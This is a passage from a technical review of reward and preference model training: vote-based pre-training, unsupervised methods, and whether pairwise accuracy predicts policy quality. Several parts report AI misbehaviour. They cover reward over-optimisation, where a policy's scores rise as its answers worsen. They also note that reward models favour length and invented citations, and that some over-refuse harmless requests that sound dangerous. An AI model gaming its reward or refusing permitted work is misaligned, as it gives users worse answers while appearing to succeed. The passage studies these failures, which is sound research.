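Some of this may come from bad labels. In one example from Chatbot Arena, a user asks for a proof or a counterexample to the claim that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a+c$ divides $b+d$. The claim is false, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9 but 5 does not divide 13. The voter preferred an answer that "proves" it. The vote-trained model scored that answer −1.84 and the correct one 0.76, which means it was 93% confident in the correct one. Because the voter chose the other answer, the comparison adds 2.67 to the loss, almost four times as much as a 50% prediction would. As a model becomes more confident,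 such labels raise its average loss even if its accuracy stays the same.

### Length and formatting

The team looked for a more systematic cause in style. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to get more votes. A model that has learned only this pattern will exaggerate it, because if the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the model is right most often by choosing the longer answer every time.

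That is roughly what happened early in training. The model was right in 82% of the validation pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, its accuracy stayed about the same when voters preferred the longer answer and kept rising when they preferred the shorter one. The link between length and the model's choices weakened with more data and larger models, but it remained stronger than the link between length and the votes. Formatting followed the same pattern, with a weaker effect.

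If a model grows less fond of length while the people or models who label a test still favour it, the test will show no progress. To check, the Qwen team added a correction for style. For each pair, it compares the two answers on four features: length, and the numbers of lists, headings and passages in bold. For feature $k$, with values $z_k$ in the two answers, the difference is

$$Z_k = \frac{z_k(y_0) - z_k(y_1)}{z_k(y_0) + z_k(y_1)},$$

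so answers of 300 and 200 tokens differ by 0.2. After putting the four differences on a common scale, the team combined them with the model's score gap $\Delta$:

$$R = \alpha \Delta + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k Z_k.$$

A regression on the test's own labels sets $\alpha$ and the four $\beta_k$. If the labels favour long answers, the $\beta$ for length adjusts for this, so being neutral about length no longer lowers the model's score.

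The correction made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines. On Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4 labels, it lowered the loss substantially, and the reduction grew with model size and training length. It also put the 72B model ahead of the 7B model on two of the three tests. But even after the correction, more votes brought no clear improvement. The Qwen team calls this an open question and suspects other conflicts between what forum users and chat users want. The team's model card, *WorldPM-72B*, describes a subjective score as an average over many qualities, some of which improve with training while others get worse.

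Training on public votes is therefore more useful for teaching a model to notice faults than for teaching it a particular group's taste. Developers still need the target comparisons to teach that taste.

### Fine-tuning with and without the votes

The most relevant experiment for small datasets compares models with and without the vote stage after fine-tuning on three datasets. HelpSteer2 supplied about 7,000 comparisons, UltraFeedback 100,000, and a mixture from the RLHFlow project 800,000. Each cell in the table gives style-corrected accuracy in percent, first without the vote stage and then with it. The last row is the plain average of all 18 accuracy tests that *WorldPM* reports.

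| Test | 7B, 7,000 | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B, 7,000 | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 63.3 → 64.9 | 63.2 → 63.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 88.0 → 96.4 | 92.4 → 95.4 | 95.9 → 96.8 | 96.7 → 98.3 | 96.3 → 97.5 | 97.5 → 98.2 |
| PPE, mathematics | 71.0 → 71.6 | 71.8 → 74.4 | 79.0 → 80.2 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
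| PPE, IFEval | 58.8 → 57.3 | 57.4 → 57.0 | 62.1 → 62.4 | 59.2 → 63.6 | 60.6 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 65.4 |
| RM-Bench, code | 57.7 → 61.0 | 59.2 → 62.9 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 81.3 → 84.0 | 77.5 → 79.8 | 81.5 → 82.6 | 84.9 → 87.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 | 84.2 → 84.5 |
| OffsetBias | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
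| RewardBench, Safety | 90.7 → 94.5 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 90.9 → 92.0 | 92.0 → 93.5 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 92.1 → 92.0 |
| Average of 18 tests | 75.8 → 78.5 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 78.6 → 79.9 | 78.0 → 81.3 | 79.6 → 81.0 | 82.0 → 82.3 |

Training on the votes first helped most when the fine-tuning dataset was smallest. For the 72B model, the average gain shrank from 3.3 points with 7,000 comparisons to 0.3 with 800,000, and seven of the 18 scores fell with the larger dataset. After training on the votes, the 7B model fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons matched the average score of the 7B model fine-tuned directly on 800,000. It was better at spotting planted errors but worse at mathematics and precise instructions.

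Not every score rose. With 7,000 comparisons, the 7B model lost 1.5 points on IFEval, which is odd because that was one of the few objective tests on which it had improved during the vote stage. During the vote stage, the models also became better at recognising harmful requests but more likely to misjudge harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game.

Fine-tuning can also undo some of what a model learned from the votes. Before fine-tuning, the vote-trained model scored about 90% on OffsetBias and on RM-Bench's chat pairs. After fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, the 7B and 72B versions both scored 82.2% on the chat pairs. The team suspects that fine-tuning easily disturbs simple features. A developer who starts from such a model should therefore test it for planted errors before and after fine-tuning.

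#### Accuracy without the style correction

The correction makes the table harder to apply in practice. It uses the test's labels to cancel a model's bias towards long or heavily formatted answers, so it makes the models with the strongest bias look better than they are. A developer who uses the scores for best-of-N or reinforcement learning has no such correction.

Without it, the vote stage looks about twice as useful for the 7B model with 7,000 comparisons, raising accuracy by an average of 5.3 points. Accuracy rises from 62.5% to 74.9% on Chat Hard, from 63.8% to 82.4% on OffsetBias and from 51.9% to 65.1% on RM-Bench's chat pairs. Much of the benefit of the 15 million votes evidently comes from training the model not to score answers higher just for being longer, which 7,000 comparisons are too few to do.

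### The missing chat-tuned baseline

The paper doesn't state whether training began from the pretrained or the chat-tuned Qwen2.5. It calls the model it trains "Qwen2.5-7B" and the one that generates answers "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct", which suggests the pretrained version. The largest model did start from the pretrained version. A copy of its model card, *WorldPM-72B*, lists Qwen2.5-72B as the base model, and Qwen lists that model's training stage as pre-training.

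The model without the vote stage was therefore most likely a pretrained model with a new scoring layer. With 7,000 comparisons, batches of 128 and two passes, it had only about 110 updates to learn to score. The other model started with a scoring layer already trained over about 1,500 updates, and part of the gain may come from this head start. No run trained a chat-tuned model, which is usually a better starting point, on the same 7,000 comparisons.

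Results from other teams give a rough idea of whether training on public votes first helps. The table compares RewardBench scores, each the average of the four categories without the style correction. All the models were trained on some form of HelpSteer2.

| Starting model | Vote stage | Fine-tuning | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | No | 7,000 comparisons | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | Yes | 7,000 comparisons | 89.7 |
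| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | No | Ratings of about 20,000 answers | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, pretrained | No | 7,000 comparisons | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, pretrained | Yes | 7,000 comparisons | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | No | 6,766 comparisons | 91.5 |

The third row comes from Ahrabian's team and the last from Nvidia's. At the larger size, directly fine-tuning a chat-tuned model came within a point of the model first trained on 15 million votes. Nvidia's team started from the same chat-tuned model and, with better training methods, beat the vote-trained model's score. At the smaller size, starting from the chat-tuned model closed more than half of the gap to the vote-trained model.

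These comparisons involve different model families, labels and training methods, so they can't replace a controlled test. The 7B result also depends on training with ratings, since Ahrabian's team usually got much lower scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. Still, the vote stage seems to replace some of what chat tuning provides. Adding it to a chat-tuned model could bring only a small gain, especially on ordinary chat and safety. The gain might be larger on planted errors, where Nvidia's model also did badly.

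### Choosing and training better answers

The Qwen team also used its preference models to pick the best of 64 answers. The 7B preference models chose among answers from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and the 72B ones among answers from Qwen2.5 72B Instruct. Language models judged the chosen answers on two tests, Arena Hard and AlpacaEval. Each cell again gives the score without the vote stage, then with it.

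| Test | 7B, 7,000 | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B, 7,000 | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 65.9 → 70.3 | 67.9 → 72.1 | 72.4 → 74.6 | 88.5 → 89.7 | 89.2 → 90.4 | 90.4 → 90.8 |
| Arena Hard, corrected for style | 65.1 → 70.2 | 66.2 → 70.4 | 72.8 → 74.3 | 88.5 → 90.5 | 88.8 → 90.7 | 91.1 → 91.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.7 → 46.3 | 46.2 → 46.4 | 53.2 → 51.0 | 60.3 → 63.4 | 60.0 → 63.7 | 65.5 → 66.3 |
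| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 40.0 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.1 | 46.2 → 46.3 | 53.3 → 55.5 | 56.8 → 59.8 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

The gains on Arena Hard were consistent, but two AlpacaEval scores fell with 800,000 comparisons. Arena Hard's judge is told to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is asked only which answer people would find better. In an earlier experiment, models trained on votes but not fine-tuned each picked one of 256 answers, and their picks became shorter as training went on. The 72B model's Arena Hard results improved until about 10 million pairs, but its AlpacaEval results were best after only 600,000.

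More votes also tended to help models that were later fine-tuned, but most of the benefit came from the first 5 million pairs. After that, accuracy on questions with checkable answers rose fairly steadily, while the best-of-64 results went up and down. A developer without the resources to train on 15 million pairs could therefore stop much earlier.

Finally, the team fine-tuned two 72B preference models on Alibaba's private comparisons. Only one of the models had first been trained on the public votes. The team then used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with GRPO.

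| Test | Without the vote stage | With the vote stage |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 |
| In-house, code | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| In-house, open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| In-house, creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| In-house, following instructions | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| MT-Bench, 1 to 10 | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 |

All eight scores rose. The abstract reports gains of 4% to 8% on the in-house tests, which fits code, writing and instructions if the percentages mean points, but mathematics gained only 2.3 points and open questions 1.1. Scores on the public tests rose less, perhaps because they were already high. The paper doesn't give the size of the private dataset or report any repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how much improvement a developer with 7,000 comparisons could expect.

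### Replications and later work

Apparently nobody has repeated the experiment. The Qwen team has published the 72B model and its three fine-tuned versions, but *WorldPM*'s collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contains none of the smaller models, and the paper's page there lists no dataset. NielsRogge, in *Release WorldPM 15M Preference Data and link models on Hugging Face*, asked the team to publish the pairs.

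A developer who can run a 72B model can download the existing one and fine-tune it, which Qwen recommends over using it unchanged. Anyone who wants a smaller model has to rebuild the dataset from Stack Exchange and repeat the training. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, a 7B model would need roughly 900 hours on one graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, and a 72B model would need about ten times as long. That is much less computation than ordinary pre-training but far more than fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons, which takes an hour or so.

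Later projects have moved away from raw votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a model on each of the popular public preference datasets and another on all of them together, and none matched a model trained on the project's own curated comparisons. This is consistent with the Qwen team's results, because Stack Exchange is a single, well-moderated source, while the public datasets mix labels from many people and models that often disagree.

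Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used no votes and instead pre-trained on answers sampled from many language models. Their 7B model beat the 72B vote-trained model by 5.8 points on average. The comparison isn't quite even, because only their model is given a reference answer when it scores another answer.

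## Can a model learn to judge answers without labelled comparisons?

A model can learn to judge answers without labelled comparisons, but not well enough to replace labels. Preference models trained only on web pages rank answers better than chance, but the best of them scored 13 to 16 points lower than models trained from the same starting model with labelled data. Other methods also begin with unlabelled material, but most use labels at another stage, and one uses more than a million.

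### Picking the true continuation of a web page

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, join web pages into one long stream and cut it into pieces of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each piece serve as the prompt. The remaining 1,024 count as the preferred answer, and the continuations of all the other pieces in the batch count as rejected answers. Take a batch of $B$ pieces with beginnings $p_i$ and continuations $r_i$, and let $\Delta_{ij} = s(p_i, r_i) - s(p_i, r_j)$ be the score gap between the true continuation of piece $i$ and the continuation of piece $j$. The loss is

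$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ij}),$$

which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged over every pairing of a true continuation with a wrong one.

Suppose a batch contains three pages. One asks for the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a diagonal of 56 feet, and goes on to give the answer, 16 feet. Another explains why light takes the path it does, and the last works out how much paint a room needs. The model might give these scores:

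| Beginning | Continuation about height | Continuation about light | Continuation about paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a room | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Path of light | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Paint for a room | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Each row yields two comparisons. For the page about height, the score gaps are 2.0 and 0.5, with losses of 0.127 and 0.474. The losses are 0.127 and 0.079 for the page about light, and 0.474 and 0.201 for the page about paint. The average of all six losses is 0.247. Nearly two thirds of the total loss comes from the two comparisons between the pages about rooms, because those pages are the hardest to tell apart.

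Fan and colleagues add a second term that keeps all the scores close to zero:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[s(p_i, r_i)^2 + \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_i, r_j)^2\Big].$$

With their setting of $c = 0.01$, it adds 0.020 in the example. It makes the model less likely to become very confident based on accidental patterns in web text.

Each run used 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages, split into about 7,200 pieces, fewer than the number of prompts in HelpSteer2. But in a batch of 32, the beginning of each piece is paired with 31 wrong continuations, so a run contains about 220,000 comparisons.

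#### Results against models trained on labels

The table gives the finished models' scores, along with the best score that Fan and colleagues list for a labelled model of similar size.

| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best labelled model of similar size, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 65.6 | 36.2 | 75.5 |
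| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 68.8 |

The paper calls these results competitive because all four models rank in the top ten for their size on RewardBench 2. But each ranking contains only 4 to 12 models, and the 7B ranking excludes the stronger 8B models.

A fairer comparison uses the same starting model. On RewardBench, Ahrabian's team got 86.5 from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with labelled data, compared with 73.8 from training on web pages. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues got 73.3 with labelled data, compared with 57.0 from web pages. The web pages still provide useful information, since the 7B model beat several older models on RewardBench 2 that were trained on labelled data.

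The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 16.1 points in mathematics, 5.4 in safety and 7.4 in the remaining categories, with an average gain of 7.7. Accuracy started close to the 25% expected from guessing because a new scoring layer has random weights. Five random versions of that layer averaged 26%.

These gains are also somewhat inflated, because each is the highest point on a training curve and the peaks come at different points in training. In one variant, every group of categories gained at least 1.7 points at its peak while the average gained only 0.8, so the figures can't all come from the same saved model. Finding the peak also takes a labelled test set, so a developer with no labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

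These experiments do not include a later stage of training on labelled comparisons. Fan and colleagues suggest combining their method with human labels in future work, so it is still unknown whether the method would help a model learn more from a few thousand comparisons.

#### Does the model learn more than topic?

A model can win most of these comparisons by checking whether the continuation is about the same thing as the beginning. If the wrong continuations come from random pages, the score that minimises the loss is

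$$s^*(p, r) = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r)} + c(p),$$

where $P(r \mid p)$ is the probability of the continuation after this beginning and $P(r)$ its probability after any beginning. "The height is 16 feet" and "the height is 18 feet" are both far more likely after the room problem than after a random page. A perfect model would still score 16 higher, since most web pages give the right answer. But training never shows it the same solution with a wrong number, and once it scores both answers well above text from other pages, the gradient is too small to teach it the difference.

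Several of the same researchers tested this problem with images in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026). They froze Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images and text, and trained only a linear scoring layer to rank an image's real caption above a wrong one. When the wrong captions came from other images, the scoring layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model. Training did transfer when a program made the wrong captions by changing a detail in the real one, such as a red fence to a blue one.

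The web pages probably helped because the batches weren't random. Neighbouring pieces of the stream often come from the same page, so many wrong continuations share the beginning's topic, notation and style. When Fan and colleagues cut the text only at the ends of sentences, they had to discard many pieces, which left batches of unrelated pages, and the average gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. Cutting in mid-sentence also lets a model recognise the right continuation by its grammar, but this is a less likely reason for the better results because it makes the training task easier.

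The answers to a mathematics question in RewardBench 2 all address the same problem, so a model can't tell them apart by topic alone. The large gain on these questions suggests that the model learned something about whether one step follows from another.

A test with reinforcement learning is less convincing. Fan and colleagues used their 7B preference model to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on competition mathematics, and its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. The same preference model, before any training and with a random scoring layer, raised accuracy to 39.9%. Training the preference model on web pages therefore accounts for only about a seventh of the improvement. Using two Skywork models trained on 26 million curated comparisons gave accuracies of 41.9% and 43.9%, so this test hardly separates good preference models from untrained ones.

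#### Making wrong answers by editing right ones

The caption study suggests an inexpensive way to avoid the topic problem. An edited caption has the same subject and style as the original and usually the same length, so the model has to detect the changed fact to tell them apart. With an equal number of comparisons, training the scoring layer on the edits raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points more than training it on a curated dataset. That advantage depended on freezing the rest of the model, since training all the weights on the curated comparisons raised accuracy by 11 points.

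The scoring layer, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, beat GPT-4o, now an old model, by 6.6 points on one benchmark and roughly matched it on two others. The researchers used labels only to choose which of the model's layers to read, but the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last one. A developer would therefore still need a small labelled set to choose the layer.

The edits also determine which errors the model learns to penalise. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the edits had about the same benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations. A finance developer could try the same approach by swapping figures or ratios in good answers. The model would probably get better at catching these swaps, but it might learn nothing about bad advice.

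### Recognising which model wrote an answer

Dou and colleagues, whose 7B model beat the 72B model trained on forum votes, built their comparisons from authorship. Their method, POLAR, uses a pool of 184 language models, 78 of which are versions of one model saved at different points in its training. For each opening passage, a program picks two models at random. One model writes two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the other writes $B_1$. The preference model reads the passage $p$ with $A_1$ as a reference, and learns to score $A_2$ above $B_1$:

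$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big).$$

This loss trains the model to score an answer by how closely it resembles the reference, so the score measures quality only when the reference is good. If a weak model wrote the reference, a second answer from that model should score higher than a strong model's answer.

The training data contained 3.6 trillion tokens, and pretrained models generated about 99% of them by continuing ordinary text. Training the 7B model took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the text. By comparison, repeating the vote stage with a 7B model would take roughly 900 GPU-hours.

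The model is then trained on labelled data, for which people ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst. This training took only half an hour on 16 processors. Dou and colleagues call the labelled set small, but it is fifteen times the maximum size of a small dataset by this report's definition, and they report no run with fewer labels.

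The table shows what each part of the method contributes. It gives each preference model's pairwise accuracy and the average score of the language model InternLM3 8B Instruct on 20 tests after reinforcement learning with that preference model. InternLM3 8B Instruct averaged 56.5 before this training.

| Preference model | Pairwise accuracy, % | Language model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8B, labels only | 63.3 | 57.6 |
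| 1.8B, labels and reference | 72.6 | 59.5 |
| 1.8B, labels, reference and pre-training | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| 7B, labels only | 70.8 | 59.7 |
| 7B, labels and reference | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| 7B, labels, reference and pre-training | 76.3 | 63.2 |

Nearly all the improvement in pairwise accuracy comes from the reference. Pre-training added 1.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger one. It helped more in reinforcement learning, where it added 3.2 and 2.4 points. The labels are still necessary, because the 1.8B model was only 66.3% accurate after pre-training alone, about the same as a general-purpose measure of text similarity.

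Dou and colleagues also showed the reference to other developers' preference models, which had never trained with one, and this lowered the models' average accuracy.

#### The cost of needing a reference

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer is that there are three. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69, and a reworded version scores −1.34. An answer that spells out the word, counts correctly and concludes "3" scores −6.48. Wrong answers score between −9.5 and −10.9. The correct answers all score above the wrong ones, but the answer that spells out the word is penalised far more for its different style than the reworded version is.

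In another example, the task is to write a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An original and accurate summary scores −6.92, while one that copies the reference but wrongly mentions magic and dark wizards scores −7.71. A good answer that takes a different approach from the reference can therefore score only slightly higher than a bad imitation of it.

For reinforcement learning, the developer can prepare references in advance. Dou and colleagues had strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write them for 1.25 million prompts. The references alone don't explain the improvement, because training InternLM3 directly on them left its average at 56.4. Best-of-N for live users is harder because each new prompt needs a reference first. A developer who can get a good reference that quickly could show it to the user instead. Early tests suggest that a reference from a similar problem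 may also work, which would make this easier.

### A judge that trains on its own verdicts

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, use unlabelled answers to improve a generative judge, which writes its reasoning before naming the better answer. The procedure has four stages:

1. A helper model, Qwen3 14B, trains on 40,500 comparisons from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, which include people's written feedback. It reads two answers and the label, and learns to explain why the winner is better.
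2. The helper writes explanations for about a million labelled comparisons from public datasets. The judge, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, learns to produce both the explanation and the verdict.
3. The judge picks winners among 750,000 unlabelled examples from Stack Exchange, and a program keeps the 500,000 most confident verdicts. The helper explains those, and the judge trains again on the enlarged collection. This stage runs three times.
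4. The judge has a final round of fine-tuning on HelpSteer3.

The helper drafts four explanations for each comparison, and a program keeps the most specific one. If $z$ is the explanation, $s$ the prompt with both answers, and $l$ the label, the explanation's score is

$$\text{Score} = -\frac{\log \pi(z \mid s, l)}{\log \pi(z)}.$$

Suppose a specific explanation has a log-probability of −60 in context and −120 on its own, while a generic one has −40 and −50. Their scores are −0.5 and −0.8, so the specific one ranks higher even though the generic one is more probable.

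This kind of self-training can reinforce mistakes. The helper explains whichever answer the judge picked, so a wrong verdict becomes a well-argued training example. The confidence filter reduces this problem. In tests, keeping 500,000 examples per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000.

The judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a judge trained on the same million labels without explanations and 76.0% for an ordinary scoring model. The extended version of the paper, *GRAM-R²* (2025), removes parts of the training method one at a time. Accuracy fell to 80.4% without the explanations, but only to 82.6% without the million labelled comparisons. The judge trained without those million comparisons still depends on the 40,500 comparisons with written feedback, which cost more per item than plain labels.

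The judge's explanations aren't always sound, even when its verdict matches the label. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The preferred answer gives an imaginary number, and the judge's explanation describes the other answer, that the mean is undefined in the real numbers, as "factually wrong". The rejected answer was right by the usual definition, which covers only non-negative numbers.

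#### Adapting the judge with 1,000 labels

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the judge adapts to a particular task. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 8,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons about either science and engineering or code, then tested it on held-out comparisons of the same kind. With 1,000 science and engineering comparisons, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a judge trained on those comparisons alone. It also remained more accurate than a judge that had first trained on the million labelled comparisons.

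The result supports starting from a model that can already judge answers, but the 17.1-point gap probably overstates the benefit for a new field. The helper had trained on HelpSteer3, so its explanations already reflected what that dataset's annotators value, and the judge's training also ends with fine-tuning on HelpSteer3. If a developer's experts apply different standards, the starting model would match them less closely. The gap also partly reflects how hard it is to train a judge from scratch on 1,000 examples. A fairer baseline for a small dataset would be a scoring model fine-tuned on the same 1,000 comparisons.

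### Reading users' reactions

People who chat with a language model sometimes reveal what they think of an answer in their next message. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

To find more positive examples, the team also counted a relevant follow-up question as a mildly positive reaction. The open language model gpt-oss-120b sorted the reactions into four levels, from rejection to satisfaction, plus a neutral group that the team mostly discarded. This left 186,000 answers, each assigned a level rather than paired with a competing answer.

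The preference model learns to predict the probabilities that the reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. A developer can compare these scores across prompts, as with scores from models trained on ratings.

The model built on Qwen3 8B scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below most of the models in the paper that were trained on labelled comparisons. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer looks more polished, it scored 69.7%, compared with 47.8% for Nvidia's 70B model. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The newer starting model may also have helped.

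No labelled stage follows, but the method still relies on users' judgements, which can be a poor guide. Many users complained when the model rightly refused a dangerous request. The team used gpt-oss-120b to find these cases and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. Without the correction, the 4B version's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on requests that a model should refuse, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests that a model should answer, so the corrected version probably favours refusals too much.

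With the same amount of data, models were also consistently more accurate when trained on reactions from ten times as many users. A company that already runs a chat service could collect such data at little cost, while one with a handful of expert users would get few reactions and little variety.

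## Does higher accuracy on comparisons lead to better answers?

In best-of-N, a preference model with higher pairwise accuracy usually picks better answers. In reinforcement learning, the link between accuracy and answer quality is much weaker, and the most accurate preference model can be among the worst to train with. Most studies of training routes report only accuracy, so they don't always show which route leads to better answers. *WorldPM* is a partial exception because it also tested its vote stage in best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

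### Why the two can part

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Public test sets mostly contain answers from other models, often of very different quality. Two answers from the same policy tend to be similar, so they are harder to rank. The policy also changes during reinforcement learning, and its later answers may be unlike anything in the preference model's training data.

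Pairwise accuracy also counts every pair equally, while best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring answer. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain an invented citation, and the preference model scores those answers above all others but ranks every other pair correctly. About 3.9% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so accuracy is about 96%. Yet best-of-64 picks an answer with an invented citation whenever at least one of the 64 has one, which happens 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning also raises the 2% itself, because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

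*Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves that mistakes about the best answers do far more damage than mistakes about poor ones. In one example, a preference model ranks the best answers in reverse order. If it reverses only the top tenth, it still ranks 99% of random pairs correctly.

### What RewardBench 2 scores predict

Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict results in use. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and had each of 113 preference models pick one. The prompts came from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instructions and chat. The average quality of a model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

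That correlation is probably higher than a developer choosing between good candidates would find. The 113 models ranged from poor to excellent, and a wide range makes a correlation larger. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice between answers mattered less.

They then used 17 preference models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on similar data averaged 60.3.

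| Preference models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with labels reversed on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's comparisons | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

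The nine models in the top row all brought the policy to a score of about 60, although their own benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. The best result, 60.7, came from a model that scored only 55.5 on RewardBench 2. Each figure is the score of the best saved version from several runs, so it doesn't show any decline later in training.

Across all 17 models, these scores give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and PPO results, but only because three of the models are deliberately bad. Without those three, the correlation is −0.72 with PPO and 0.65 with best-of-16. The benchmark can therefore rule out a broken preference model, but it is little help in choosing which working one to train with. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE.

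#### When the preference model and the policy don't match

The three Llama-based models had the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, yet they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the preference model and the policy having different starting models, and recommend using the same one for both. The difference can be small, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differ only in their chat tuning. A mismatch in prompts seems to matter too, based on the results of the two models trained only on Skywork's comparisons.

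The cause is unclear. The Llama-based models picked well among the policy's answers in best-of-16, so they could judge the answers it gave at the start. They may have judged its later answers less well, or the spread of their scores may have caused the problem. Loosening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its original version did not help. The evidence comes from only three mismatched models and one policy. The team left out models from other families because PPO is hard to set up when the policy and reward model split text into tokens differently.

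Despite this result, downloading a strong general preference model and fine-tuning it on a few thousand comparisons is still sensible for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues instead suggest copying the recipe of a high-scoring preference model and applying it to the policy's own starting model.

### Over-optimisation

If a policy trains for long enough against an imperfect preference model, the model's scores keep rising while the policy's answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and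 scored the answers with the large one.

They tracked how far each policy had moved using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-N it is approximately $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the large model's grades followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

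where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model and the method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, for example, best-of-N works best at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 answers, and anything beyond that lowers quality.

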